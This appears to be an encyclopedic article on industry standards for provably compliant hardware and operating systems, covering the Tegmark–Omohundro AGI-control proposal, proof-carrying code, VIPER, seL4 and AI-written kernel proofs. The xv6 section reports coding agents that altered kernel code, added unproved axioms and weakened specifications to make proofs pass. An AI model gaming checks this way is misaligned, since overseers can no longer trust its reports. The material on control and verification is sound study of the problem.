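# Industry standards for provably compliant hardware and operating systems

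## The proposal and the ideas it rests on

Provably compliant hardware is hardware that can be proved to meet a formal specification, a mathematical statement of what a system must and must not do. One example would be a chip that refuses to run any program without a proof of good behaviour. *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), by the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, proposed an industry standard for such hardware and for operating systems that follow the same rule. The paper is about how people could keep control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that equals or surpasses people at most kinds of mental work. No such standard exists as of October 2026, but parts of one exist in other industries. Engineers have proved an operating system kernel correct, chip makers sell components that guard secret keys, and regulators of aircraft and railways demand more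 evidence where a failure would do more harm.

### The 2023 proposal

The case starts from a property of mathematical proof. However capable an AI system becomes, it cannot prove a false theorem, and a short program can check a proof no matter who or what supplied it. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore want safety to depend on checking proofs, and not on judging the character of the systems that write them. They set out three steps:

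1. AI discovers algorithms and knowledge, as neural networks already do in training.
2. AI turns these discoveries into proof-carrying code: software delivered with a proof, checkable by the receiver, that running it meets a stated specification.
3. A global industry standard makes powerful hardware and operating systems run only code that proves compliance with "risk-commensurate specifications", meaning stricter ones where the possible harm is greater.

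The authors expect, in what they call a controversial view, that the powerful programs people finally deploy will mostly not be neural networks, because the insides of a language model look too messy to verify. Either an AI system would write conventional software directly, or researchers would extract the algorithm from a trained network using mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their answers. How much the standard relies on this expectation depends on what the specification requires. Engineers could prove that the program running a neural network stays inside its own memory without proving anything about what the network writes. But a chip that required a proof about the network's behaviour would not run today's language models.

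The paper defines a *provably compliant system* as any hardware, software or social arrangement that provably meets a formal specification. It defines *provably compliant hardware* in two ways. Its table of terms covers any hardware that meets its specification, while its running text ties the term to hardware under the control of a "provable contract". The wider definition is more useful because it includes one of the paper's own examples, a lock that opens if and only if someone uses the right key. A *provable contract* is secure hardware that checks an action against a formal specification before the action happens. It is modeled on the smart contract, a blockchain program that carries out the terms of a deal automatically. A *provable meta-contract* applies such checks to the writing and amending of other contracts, for instance by fixing a voting procedure or requiring every contract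 to respect local law.

In one scenario, a terrorist group asks an AI system to design a virus, hires a laboratory to synthesise the DNA and spreads the result by drone. Under the proposal, the group would have to defeat several devices to do this. The design software would not output a design without a proof of safety, the GPUs (the processors that run most AI) would not run an uncertified program, and the synthesis machine and drones would not operate without proofs of their own.

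Tegmark and Omohundro would start with nuclear weapons and biological laboratories, because an attacker who took them over could kill on a vast scale. The GPUs that would run AGI would come next, along with the factories that make them and the supply chains those factories need. Controlling this second group would let people limit how fast frontier AI advances, as well as block misuse.

The proposal compares AI regulation with drug regulation. A drug company must satisfy experts at a regulator before it sells a drug, and an AI developer would likewise have to show that its system is safe. The analogy fits who must show safety better than it fits how approval is decided, because drug regulators weigh statistical evidence and can use judgement, whereas the chip would accept only a valid proof.

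The paper's subtitle calls this "the only path" to controllable AGI. The argument for "only" rests on Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that holds in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. Because computers have a finite number of states, the paper argues that a safety property without a proof must be violated somewhere, and that a sufficiently capable adversary may find the violation. The inference is sound for a mathematical description of a finite machine, since one could in principle prove a true property by checking every state. But the theorem puts no limit on the length of the proof, so a program may be safe even though every proof of its safety is too long to find or store. Failing to find a proof therefore does not show that a violation exists, and a standard that requires proofs would exclude some safe programs along with the dangerous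 ones.

### How proof-carrying code works

Proof-carrying code appeared in Necula and Lee's *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (1996), two years before the doctoral thesis by George Necula to which Tegmark and Omohundro credit it. The paper applied the method to the kernel, the core of an operating system, which controls memory and devices. Applications sometimes place a small routine of their own inside the kernel for speed. One example is a packet filter, which inspects each message arriving from the network and decides whether to pass it to the application. A faulty or malicious filter could overwrite the kernel's own data. Necula and Lee wanted the kernel to be able to accept such a routine even from an unknown source.

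The receiver first publishes a safety policy with three components: a procedure that turns any program into a logical condition, the rules of inference that a proof may use, and a precondition, which is what the receiver guarantees to be true when it starts the program. The producer runs the procedure on its program, proves the resulting condition, and sends the program and the proof together. The receiver derives the condition again from the code it received, so that it doesn't have to trust the producer's version, and checks that the attached proof is a valid proof of exactly that condition. If it is, the receiver runs the code at full speed with no further checks.

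Their packet filters show this on a small scale. A filter may write only to a scratch region of 16 bytes, and the processor writes 8 bytes at a time. The kernel promises to put the starting address of the region in a register (a storage slot in the processor) called r3. Writing "wr(a)" for "it is safe to write at address a", the relevant part of the precondition is:

> for every j, if 0 ≤ j < 16 and j is a multiple of 8, then wr(r3 + j)

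Take the simplest program that writes anything:

```
store r0 at address r3 + 8
return
```

The procedure works backwards from the last instruction. The return adds no requirement. The store requires its target to be writable, so the condition for the whole program is that the precondition implies wr(r3 + 8). Setting j to 8 in the general statement above proves this, because 8 lies between 0 and 16 and is a multiple of 8.

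Suppose an attacker changes the 8 in the program to 16, one step past the end of the region. The receiver derives a new condition, wr(r3 + 16). The old proof no longer matches it, and no new proof exists, because the precondition covers only values of j below 16. The attacker may alter the code, the proof or both, but the receiver will accept the result only if the program still obeys the policy.

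The same method works for programs with branches, though the conditions become more complex. In another of Necula and Lee's examples, a program may change an entry in a kernel table only if a tag beside the entry is not zero. The program tests the tag before it writes, so the condition becomes "if the tag is not zero, the entry is writable", which is exactly what the kernel's precondition provides.

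Checking a proof takes little computation because the checker only has to confirm that each of a finite series of steps follows from earlier ones by a published rule. Finding a proof is harder because the steps have to be chosen, and the number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with their length. Necula and Lee measured the difference on four filters of 8 to 47 instructions, using a workstation of the time. Their theorem prover took about 5 to 10 seconds to find a proof when it needed no human help. The checker, about five pages of C code, took between 0.8 and 2.4 milliseconds. One of the proved filters ran faster than a standard filter that the kernel interpreted instruction by instruction, and the time saved made up for the checking time after some 1,200 packets, a little over a second of traffic on their university's network. Tegmark and Omohundro point to an even shorter checker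 for general mathematics, written in 300 lines of Python.

These four programs were tiny, and none contained a loop. To prove something about a loop, the producer has to supply an invariant, a statement that remains true on every pass and is strong enough to imply safety. Necula and Lee tried one routine with a loop, 39 instructions long, and had to write the invariant by hand. No algorithm can find a proof for every true condition of this kind. A producer who gets stuck can add a test to the program (say, "stop if the address is out of range"), which makes the proof easier but slows the program. Checking is fast relative to the length of the proof, but that length can in principle grow exponentially with the length of the program. This did not happen in Necula and Lee's examples.

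In *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), Necula doubted that proving programs after the fact would scale to realistic sizes, and had more hope for compilers that produce the proof while they translate the program. Tegmark and Omohundro instead count on AI to find the proofs. The receiver's job is the same either way. This is the method's main attraction for a standard, because people can replace the tools that find proofs as often as they like without changing the tools that check them.

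The usual alternative is a digital signature, where a device accepts code because a trusted party has signed it. Necula and Lee expected signatures to be faster to check, but a signature shows only where code came from, and a trusted party can sign an unsafe program. Someone must also guard the signing keys. The 2023 proposal lets a provable contract check signatures alongside proofs, but a standard that relied on signatures alone would depend on the signers' judgement.

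### What must be trusted, and against whom

Every guarantee of this kind has a *trusted computing base*, all the parts of a system that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. Necula included the proof checker and the soundness of the safety policy. The producer, its compiler and its theorem prover don't have to be trusted, which makes the base much smaller. Chip makers would also have to include the processor that runs the checker, the memory that holds a program between checking and running, and the circuit that blocks programs that fail the check.

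A *threat model* states which attackers, with what access and resources, a guarantee covers. Necula and Lee's attacker writes the program and may forge the proof but has no physical access to the machine, and the kernel's owner wants the check to work. The 2023 proposal changes both assumptions. Its adversary may be a superintelligent system, or people whom such a system has bribed or blackmailed, and the chip's owner may be the person who wants to run the forbidden program. The party that sets the policy can therefore no longer rely on the party that holds the device, and the logic of proof-carrying code does not address an owner who tampers with the hardware.

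Hardware security has its own tools for that situation. A *root of trust* is the component that a device's other security checks depend on, usually a small chip holding secret keys. It typically checks the first software to start, which checks the next, and so on. *Attestation* is a device's signed report of its hardware and the software it is running, and it lets a distant party verify that a data centre's chips still enforce the rule. *Tamper response* is what a device does when it detects physical intrusion, such as erasing its keys. Tegmark and Omohundro want tamper response in their hardware but concede that saboteurs could exploit it, because anyone who can trigger the erasure can disable the device.

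A *side channel* is an unintended path by which information leaks, such as the time a computation takes or the power it draws. A proof can miss side channels because it covers only what its model of the machine includes. Necula and Lee deliberately left the processor's cache and timing out of their model to keep it simple enough to trust. That was reasonable for packet filters, but it would be a serious omission for a chip that protects secret keys, since a program could obey the policy and still leak a key through its running time.

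### What an industry standard consists of

A standard consists of a document and the arrangements that give it force. The document sets *requirements*, precisely enough that two competent examiners of the same product should reach the same verdict, and specifies the *evidence* a maker must produce, such as test results, design records and perhaps proofs. Many standards grade this evidence by *assurance level*, so the makers of two products with the same function may have to meet very different demands for proof that the products perform it. *Conformity assessment* is the procedure by which a maker or an independent body shows that a product meets the standard. It ranges from the maker's own declaration to months of work in an outside laboratory. A standard is voluntary until someone with power makes it binding. A legislature can write it into law, a large buyer can refuse products that don't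 meet it, or a network operator can exclude devices without a certificate.

Tegmark and Omohundro specify some of these parts more fully than others. They are clear enough that the chip must run only code that has a valid proof. A mandate on every provider of sufficiently powerful hardware would make this requirement binding. They describe enforcement as fully automated, which is right for programs, because the checker performs a conformity assessment each time someone loads new code. But a checker cannot certify the silicon it runs on, so somebody still has to examine the chips and the factories that make them, and decide how much evidence is enough. Tegmark and Omohundro also don't specify how powerful "sufficiently powerful" is, how to measure risk, or which specification belongs to each degree of risk. They write that society would agree on the safety standards, but they don't settle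 on a procedure for doing so.

### Three claims that "verified" can hide

Someone who calls a chip "verified" may mean any of the following:

- The design is proved: a mathematical description of the design meets a mathematical specification.
- The manufactured device matches the design.
- The specification captures what people want.

Only the claim about the design can be proved mathematically. The history of VIPER, a British microprocessor of the 1980s, shows what happens when people treat the three claims as one. The Royal Signals and Radar Establishment, a laboratory of the UK Ministry of Defence, designed VIPER for uses such as aircraft and nuclear power stations, where a hidden fault could kill. Its designers kept it simple and planned from the start for formal verification (machine-checked mathematical proof that a design meets its specification). They described the chip at four levels,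 from what each instruction does, through two intermediate models, down to the logic gates. They planned to prove that each level correctly implemented the one above.

Avra Cohn, who carried out the proofs at the University of Cambridge, explained in *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* (1989) how much of that plan remained unfinished. She had proved the first intermediate model against the top level, but both descriptions used the same expression for the arithmetic unit, so the proof did not cover the arithmetic. She had worked out how the machine behaved in the second, more detailed model but had not finished comparing the result with the top level. She knew of no formal proof at or near the level of gates. Promotional material nevertheless advertised "a proof that the chip conforms" to its specification.

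Beyond the unfinished work, Cohn argued that a proof relates one description to another, and that neither a physical chip nor a designer's intention is a description. For example, the proof work turned up minor errors in the top-level specification and the first intermediate model that the manufactured chips did not have, apparently because the manufacturers had worked from different documents. Cohn also swapped two line names when she first translated the designers' diagram into logic, and derived plausible results from the wrong machine before she noticed. The top-level specification also did not cover what happens when an operator resets the chip, so no proof against it could show that a reset works properly.

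The loose wording had commercial consequences. *User Threatens Court Action Over MoD Chip* (1990), a press report, says that Teknis, an Australian firm building a railway signalling and crossing system around VIPER, threatened to sue for misrepresentation. The ministry stood by its chip, and a written answer in Hansard (1991), the record of the UK parliament, states that no errors had been found in the VIPER design. That is compatible with Cohn's findings if "design" means the circuit sent to the manufacturers rather than the specifications she studied. *The fangs of the VIPER* (MacKenzie, 1991) took the dispute as evidence of a fundamental disagreement about what "proof" means. A standard for provably compliant hardware would have to define the term. It would also have to specify which descriptions of the hardware a proof must connect, and what other evidence must connect the lowest-level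 description to the physical chip. Tegmark and Omohundro list a formal framework for hardware as an unsolved research problem.

A proof cannot make up for a poor specification. Necula and Lee's policy for packet filters protects the kernel's memory and ensures that a filter finishes, but it sets no condition on the filter's answer, so a filter that discards every packet passes. Tegmark and Omohundro would keep the writing of specifications in human hands, with AI helping to find omissions, and would let AI write the code and the proof but never the checker. They propose to start with properties that people can state exactly, such as that nobody gains access to a computer without valid credentials. A system that meets that specification would still admit a thief with a stolen password, and there is dispute over whether anyone can write an adequate specification for harm in the physical world.

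## seL4: what a proved operating system guarantees and costs

VIPER's designers planned a chain of proofs from a specification down to logic gates but did not finish it. A group now at UNSW Sydney has come much closer to completing such a chain for software. In 2009 it proved that the C source code of the seL4 operating system kernel matches its specification, and it has since extended the proof to the machine code on some processors. seL4 is the best evidence on the operating-system half of Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal. It shows what a proved kernel guarantees, which faults the proof does not rule out, and how much work the proof takes.

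### Why a small kernel could be proved

An operating system's kernel runs in a privileged processor mode, in which software can read and change anything in the machine. Linux and other mainstream systems, which consist of tens of millions of lines of code, also run their file systems, networking and device drivers in this mode. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, applies the rule of thumb of one to three bugs per 1,000 lines and concludes that such systems contain thousands of bugs. A *microkernel* keeps in privileged mode only what cannot work outside it. Everything else runs as ordinary programs, which the kernel keeps apart so that a faulty network driver cannot overwrite the file system.

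seL4 has about 10,000 to 12,000 lines. It provides threads, separate address spaces, a way for one program to call another, a signal for synchronising them, limits on processor time, and the delivery of interrupts. It has no file system and no network code, and device drivers run outside it.

The small size matters because, according to Heiser, verification effort grows with the square of the size of the specification. One reason is that each operation must preserve the properties that all the others rely on. Dividing a specification of size n into k independent modules would ideally cut the effort from n² to k(n/k)², or n²/k. But a kernel with only essential functions is hard to divide this way, because those functions depend on one another. seL4's designers therefore could not rely on modularity and had to keep the whole kernel small.

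The design also makes some guarantees easier to state. A program can use an object, such as a page of memory or a communication channel, only if it holds a *capability* for it, a token that the kernel protects and programs cannot forge. At startup, the kernel gives all free memory to the first program and afterwards allocates none for itself. To create a thread, a program must supply memory from its own share for the kernel's records of that thread. The kernel therefore cannot run out of memory, and no program can deprive another of memory by making the kernel use it up.

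### From the specification to the machine code

The proofs connect several descriptions of the same kernel. The top level is an abstract specification of about 3,000 lines, written in the language of Isabelle/HOL, a program for writing proofs and checking every step. It describes what each kernel operation does but not how. An executable model below it adds the data structures and algorithms, and the C code is below that. A *refinement* proof between each pair of neighbouring levels shows that the more detailed description can do only what the one above it allows.

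Chained together, these proofs establish *functional correctness*, which the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* explains as the C code doing exactly what its specification says and nothing more. The specification allows no crashes or buffer overflows (writes past the end of a region of memory), so the C code cannot produce them.

A small theorem from the project, which He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, use as an example, gives an idea of the work. Theorems about programs often have this form:

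> {P} C {Q}: if P is true before program C runs, Q is true afterwards.

Here C is the operation that swaps two capabilities between their slots. P requires that the kernel's memory contains no dangling pointers (references to objects that no longer exist) and that each capability is valid in the slot it is moving to. Q requires that there are still no dangling pointers. The human proof is three lines long. It replaces the swap with the two writes that make it up, then applies an earlier theorem that a single such write creates no dangling pointer. The proof is easy because somebody had already chosen "no dangling pointers" as a property to maintain and proved the theorem about single writes. Much of the intellectual work in seL4 went into choosing such properties.

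A compiler can turn correct C code into incorrect machine code. It has hundreds of thousands of lines of code and its own bugs, and C is ambiguous enough that the same line can have a different meaning in the proof than in the compiler. The seL4 researchers use a separate set of tools to prove that the compiler's output behaves like the C code, rather than proving the compiler itself correct. This takes the compiler out of the trusted computing base.

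Functional correctness also leaves open whether the specification is any good, the same problem as with the packet filter that discards every packet. So the researchers proved three further theorems about the specification:

- Integrity: a program cannot change data without authorisation.
- Confidentiality: a program cannot learn another program's data without authorisation.
- Availability: a program cannot interfere with another's access to its resources.

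Since the code does only what the specification allows, the theorems apply to the code as well, but their guarantees depend on how the system is configured. If a designer gives two components write access to each other's memory, the integrity theorem remains true but does not protect either component from the other. Confidentiality holds only between domains that the kernel's domain scheduler separates, not between arbitrary threads. For some configurations, the project supplies a program that reads a description of access rights and provably sets up the system to match it at start-up. A standard would therefore have to examine how each device's maker had distributed the capabilities, as well as certify the kernel.

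### The assumptions, and how they have held up

Trustworthy Systems' *The Proof*, an archival page by the group that created seL4, lists what the original proof takes for granted:

- About 600 lines of assembly code, mostly for entering and leaving the kernel and for controlling hardware, are correct.
- About 1,200 lines of boot code bring the kernel into a correct initial state.
- The kernel manages the processor's caches and its records of address translation correctly.
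- The hardware works as specified, within its operating conditions, and nobody has tampered with it.
- Devices that write to memory directly, without going through the processor, are absent or behave well.
- Isabelle has checked the proof correctly, and the logic it uses is consistent.

The group considers a mistake in Isabelle very unlikely and advises anyone who is worried about the proof to worry about the other assumptions.

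The seL4 Foundation, which looks after the kernel, reports no functional correctness defects in the verified code since 2009, despite more than 15 years of deployment and hundreds of tests for every change. In the same period, the kernel's developers found small defects in every class of unverified code, including the boot code, and in the assumptions about hardware and compilers. The defect count is the Foundation's own, but anyone can inspect the code and the proofs.

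Defects outside the proof can be serious. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) describes one on 32-bit Arm processors that was in all previous versions. A program with enough authority could map a page of memory, remove the table that held the mapping, and then ask the kernel to perform cache maintenance on the page. The kernel did not check whether the page was still mapped, and the resulting fault crashed the whole system. The Foundation rated the defect critical. It affected even configurations with a complete functional correctness proof, because the proof assumes that cache maintenance is correct. The same release fixed a fault in thread switching, which the proof also assumes is correct. The fault allowed one thread to overwrite the value another had left in a particular register.

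The release after that focused on unverified configurations and code outside the scope of the proofs. In *seL4 News*, the seL4 Foundation thanks the AI company Anthropic for reporting a number of the issues. The theorems were true throughout, but that would have been little help to a user whose machine crashed. Still, the list of assumptions gave the auditors a much smaller area to search than the whole kernel, an advantage ordinary software does not offer. A standard could use this by requiring makers to publish the assumptions behind each proof and provide separate evidence for each assumption.

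### The price, and the processors it covers

The first functional correctness proof took 11 person-years, by Heiser's account, and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,500 lines of C, or about 24 lines per line of code. Other papers cite about 20 person-years. Heiser's figure leaves out work on reusable tools, which may explain the difference. The proofs have since grown to well over a million lines. Heiser maintains that the effort was no greater than for high-assurance software built by traditional methods, without proofs, but concedes that it makes sense only for a component that many systems can reuse.

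Each processor architecture needs its own proofs. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* lists the proof that the machine code matches the C code for two architectures, 32-bit Armv7 and 64-bit RISC-V, an open instruction set. For 64-bit Arm, which is used in phones and a growing number of servers, the company Proofcraft completed the confidentiality proof in 2026, having already proved functional correctness and integrity. The security theorems for 64-bit Arm now cover the C code, but users still have to trust the compiler to translate it correctly. Compilers can make mistakes, and the July 2026 seL4 release had to work around a compiler version that mistranslated one system call on RISC-V.

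Proofcraft also proved the functional correctness of a newer version of the kernel on RISC-V in 2026. This version can limit each task's processor time strictly enough for critical and less critical tasks to share a machine, as they do in cars. The proof took years, and Proofcraft now has to adapt it to 64-bit Arm. seL4's proofs for Intel processors exclude the virtualisation extensions, which help one machine run several operating systems. seL4 is therefore verified only for certain properties, in certain configurations and on certain processors, and a buyer has to check whether the proofs cover the combination they need.

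### Several cores, timing, and the programs above the kernel

The proofs cover a kernel that runs on one processor core. With several cores, another core may change the kernel's data between any two steps of an operation, so a proof has to hold for every possible interleaving. The seL4 researchers are working on a *multikernel*, in which each core runs its own copy of the kernel. This avoids most of the shared data and lets them reuse much of the single-core proof. People already use a shared-memory multicore version of seL4, but it has no proof, and the Foundation lists it among the mature configurations in which defects have been found.

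The second gap is timing. Instruction set specifications leave it out, as Necula and Lee's model did, so the proofs cannot rule out leaks through timing. Suppose two programs share a cache, and one reads memory in a pattern that depends on a secret key. Its reads push some of the other program's data out of the cache. The other program can time its own reads, notice which have become slow, and learn something about the key, even though both programs use only capabilities they hold. A remedy called *time protection* would have the kernel divide the caches between domains or clear them at each switch, and make every switch take the same time. It depends on processors that let the kernel reset everything that affects timing, and Heiser describes the work as still in progress. Some processors also have flaws that leak information through timing, which a proof about the kernel cannot fix.

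The proof of a kernel does not cover the programs that run on it. For the 2023 proposal, the most important of these would be the proof checker. seL4 could ensure that no other program alters the checker or reads its keys, but somebody would still have to prove the correctness of the checker and of whatever loads the approved code.

Building on seL4 is also hard. Heiser calls it the assembly language of operating systems, and writes that most successful products so far came from close collaboration with its creators or from companies that hired several UNSW graduates. To make it easier, his group built LionsOS, a set of small components that run on top of the kernel. A second-year student wrote its driver for one Ethernet controller, which has 569 lines, compared with 4,775 for the Linux driver. Most components in a LionsOS design for a shop's payment terminal have fewer than 500 lines. Early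 experiments suggest that automatic tools can verify components of this size one at a time, because the kernel enforces the boundaries between them.

Commercial products use seL4 mostly in embedded devices, which do a fixed job. The Chinese car maker NIO has shipped it in mass-produced electric cars since 2024, and it also runs in autonomous aircraft and in a system for communication between aircraft and the ground. At a hacking conference in 2021, the US defence research agency DARPA invited visitors to take over a drone protected by seL4, and nobody succeeded. That is encouraging, but a few days of attempts at a conference are weak evidence that seL4 would withstand a well-funded attacker with months to work.

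### What this means for data-centre servers

The machines that run frontier AI are very different from these devices. They have many cores, usually run Linux, and have accelerators that read and write memory directly. Proving Linux correct by the methods of 2009 is infeasible. By a low estimate, Linux has ten million lines of code, about 1,200 times seL4's 8,500. If its specification were larger by the same factor, the quadratic rule would put the effort at about 15 million person-years. Even if somebody could divide Linux into 1,200 fully independent modules the size of seL4, the proofs would still take about 13,000 person-years.

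Designers could get around this by leaving Linux unproved and running it on top of seL4, which is proved. seL4 can act as a *hypervisor*, software that runs whole operating systems in separate virtual machines. Linux would run in one of them, and a small component outside it would check code and decide what the accelerator may load. A fault in Linux could then stop the machine from doing useful work, but it could not disable this check. The designers would have to ensure that Linux had no other route to the accelerator, and they would have to use the hardware unit that restricts which memory a device can reach.

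On the Intel-compatible processors common in data centres, however, this arrangement relies on the parts of seL4 that have no proof. seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025) reports that a defect in the support for virtual machines, present since version 4.0.0, let a program crash the kernel. The July 2026 release fixed a worse defect, which allowed the kind of escape that a rule-enforcing hypervisor has to prevent. A malicious virtual machine, together with the program that manages it, could make the kernel jump to an address the attacker chose and run the attacker's code with full privileges.

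Neutrality, a company whose engineer found and fixed the 2025 defect, is building Atoll, a cloud platform based on seL4. It intends to extend the proofs to cover the isolation of different customers' workloads on ordinary server hardware. If it succeeds, the result would be much closer to what a data-centre standard needs than anything that exists today.

### AI and the proofs people have already written

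Tegmark and Omohundro count on AI to make proofs easy to produce, and seL4 has become a common test of whether it can. Researchers remove the proof of a theorem, give a language model the statement, and check the model's proof in Isabelle. Selene, an early attempt, used GPT-4, and FVEL trained two small open models on seL4's own proofs. In *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained AutoReal-Prover, a model with 7 billion parameters, on about 200,000 proof steps, each with an explanation. They gave it the relevant definitions and earlier theorems, and it wrote the whole proof in one go.

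He and colleagues instead alternate between the model and Isabelle. At each point their model proposes 128 next steps, and Isabelle tries them. Other programs repair steps that failed for small reasons and discard any position for which they find a counterexample. The search then continues from the most promising positions. If it gets stuck, Isabelle's conventional automatic prover, Sledgehammer, makes a last attempt.

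| System | Language model | seL4 theorems tested | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selene | GPT-4 | 340 | 27.06% |
| FVEL | 7 to 8 billion parameters | 1,077 | 8% |
| AutoReal-Prover (Zhang and colleagues) | 7 billion parameters | 660 | 51.67% |
| Sledgehammer alone | none | about 2,800 | 40.3% |
| Search with Isabelle (He and colleagues) | 7 billion parameters | about 2,800 | 77.6% |

The test sets differ, so only the last two rows can be ranked against each other. When He and colleagues ran Selene's method on their own test set with a newer model, GPT-4o, the method proved only 5.6% of it.

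The system proved 77.6% of the theorems, but these account for 36.2% of the lines in the human proofs, because many seL4 theorems have very short proofs. It proved about one in five of the theorems whose human proofs were longer than 10 lines. He and colleagues also report that their system would save 79.8% of expert effort if people wrote the opening lines of the proofs it could not complete alone. That figure gives every theorem the same weight regardless of proof length, so it mostly reflects the 77.6% that the system proved alone. The share of lines is the better guide to labour saved.

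All these models are small or old. He and colleagues also tried two much larger ones, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on the swap theorem above, and both failed, partly because they cited theorems that do not exist. But this test covered only one theorem, with about a minute of reasoning, and both models are well behind the best models of late 2026.

A more basic limit is that such tests don't show whether a system that fills in the proofs could have found the theorems. People had already stated and proved every theorem in them, and had ordered the theorems so that each follows from the ones before.

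### A new proof with frontier models

*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) provides much stronger evidence. The two MIT researchers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to verify xv6, a Unix-like teaching kernel with 6,657 lines of C and assembly that was not designed to be verified. The project took 102 days from the first idea to the finished theorem, including work on the logical framework. If the two researchers did all the human work, that is less than seven person-months, compared with 11 person-years for a kernel of similar size. The proof has about 1.6 million lines, and agents wrote nearly 1.3 million of them.

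This proof goes further than seL4's in several respects. It covers eight cores sharing memory, a file system, the boot code, the assembly code, devices that write to memory directly, and power failures at any moment. The theorem is about the bytes of the compiled kernel running on the official formal model of a RISC-V processor, so the compiler does not have to be trusted. To check the model, the researchers ran test programs on an emulator and two processor designs, and showed that the model allows the results they observed.

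The main theorem in xv6's proof specifies what may appear on the console. If a user types "echo hello world", the only permitted output is "hello world" or one of a list of error messages. This can hold only if the kernel, the shell and the file system all work correctly. The work uncovered 11 bugs in xv6. One allowed a processor to run leftover instructions from an earlier program, because the kernel did not make it discard old entries from its instruction cache. seL4's critical defect in 2026 was also in cache handling, which xv6's proof covers instead of assuming to be correct.

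The xv6 theorem is weaker in other ways, which limits the comparison with seL4. It limits what the system may print without requiring it to print anything, so a kernel that did nothing would satisfy it. Unlike seL4's confidentiality theorem, it does not show that one program cannot learn another's data. It also assumes a particular rule for the order in which cores see each other's writes, so it does not cover a processor that reorders them more freely. Finally, xv6 is a teaching system, whereas seL4 has to be fast enough for products.

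### Who writes the specification?

The people did most of the design. Kaashoek and Zeldovich set out the overall plan and were heavily involved in the specifications and intermediate layers, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper. They found the agents effective at proving a well-stated theorem but bad at introducing suitable abstractions. In the file system, for example, the agents described every operation in terms of the bytes on the disk, and the proofs became too complex to finish. The agents completed the work after the authors made them reason about files and directories instead. The agents also struggled to decide which function should control which shared data. Several times an agent spent days producing theorems without getting closer to the goal, until the authors threw the work away and gave the agent a more precise task.

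Some failures matter more for a standard because they could have produced a proof of the wrong thing. One agent could not verify a function that contained a bug, so it changed the kernel's code and added an unproved axiom to cover the gap. Others weakened specifications to make their proofs easier. In response, the researchers put specifications and proofs in separate files, which made clear to the agents what they could modify, and had the system report every axiom the final theorem depends on.

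One mistake nearly went unnoticed despite these precautions. Towards the end, the theorem about recovery from power failures turned out to be empty because it assumed that each restart began with a fresh disk, which left nothing to recover. The proof checker could not have caught this, since the theorem was true. An agent had recorded the problem in a long design document, but the authors had not read it in full and learned of the problem only when they asked whether all the work was complete.

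People don't have to read all 1.6 million lines, because they need to trust only the final theorem and the definitions that give it meaning. Most of the project's other specifications describe individual functions, and if two of them disagree, the proof of the final theorem fails. For the most general version of the theorem, the definitions take up 6,660 lines, about as many as the kernel itself, plus over 21,000 lines of processor model. Reviewing them is a large but feasible job for expert examiners, and it may well become the most expensive part of certification as proofs get cheaper.

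AI has already made proofs easier to keep up to date. Any edit to xv6 changes the compiled program and breaks proofs throughout the project, but an AI agent repaired them within several hours each time. A standard that required proof of the exact code on a device would once have made every security update slow and expensive. This evidence suggests that small changes to a small kernel no longer need to be slow or expensive.

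*LARK* (2026) offers one way to keep AI from influencing what the theorem says. The system checks GPU programs written by language models, and it sets the theorem based on the task before anyone has seen the program. An agent then writes the proof, which fails if the agent misunderstands the program. This works because such a program usually has a clear job, like multiplying two matrices, and LARK can require it to match a specification of that job. A new operating system and a rule about which AI programs a chip should refuse have no ready-made definition of correct behaviour, so people would have to write one for each.

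## OpenTitan and confidential-computing chips: what can be proved about hardware

Unlike a new operating system, a processor already has a definition of correct behaviour in its instruction set specification, which states what each instruction does to registers and memory. The seL4 and xv6 proofs assume that the chip follows this specification, and engineers can prove part of that assumption. To design a chip, they first write a *circuit description*, which states what every register will hold after each clock tick. Software turns this into a *layout*, the pattern of transistors and wires that a factory prints on silicon. Engineers can prove less about the chip at each later stage.

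| Form of the chip | What formal methods can prove | What testing or inspection must show |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction set specification | The specification has a stated property | People want that property |
| Circuit description | The circuit follows the specification for every program | Anything the specification omits, such as timing, is harmless |
| Layout | The gates compute the same functions as the circuit description | Voltages settle in time, despite heat and electrical noise |
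| Fabricated silicon | Nothing directly, because silicon is not a description | The factory printed the layout without defects or additions |
| Installed device | Its start-up and reporting procedures are sound if its keys stay secret | Nobody has opened it or connected anything to it |

### The Pentium division bug

In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely noticed that Intel's Pentium processor got some divisions wrong. For example, it calculated 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727 as about 1.33374 instead of about 1.33382.

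The chip divided much as people do on paper, choosing one digit of the answer at a time and keeping a remainder. Its digits ran from −2 to 2. At each step it multiplied the remainder r by 4 and subtracted the chosen digit q times the divisor d. The method works because of an invariant:

> if r lies between −⅔d and ⅔d, some digit q from −2 to 2 brings 4r − qd back into the same range.

When r is at the top of its range, 4r is ⅔d more than 2d, so choosing q = 2 leaves a remainder of ⅔d. The Pentium looked up each quotient digit in a table, and five entries that should have held 2 held 0. A division that used one of these entries was left with a remainder too large for any later digit to correct.

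Testing was unlikely to rule this out. Two numbers in the common 64-bit format have 2^104 possible combinations of fractional digits, and only a few of these reach a bad entry. A proof instead has to show that each table entry preserves the invariant for every remainder that leads to it. Intel set aside $475 million to replace chips, then invested heavily in formal verification. In 2009 its engineers reported that proof had become their main way of checking the arithmetic units in Core i7 processors.

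### CHERI and the proof of a whole processor

Researchers can now prove the correctness of much more than a single operation. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of Observational Correctness for the CHERIoT-Ibex Processor* (Ploix, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) verifies most of a small open-source processor that Microsoft designed for embedded devices. The processor implements CHERI, an instruction-set extension that makes the processor itself enforce memory permissions. CHERI is meant to stop buffer overflows and other memory errors, which Microsoft blamed in 2019 for 70% of security vulnerabilities.

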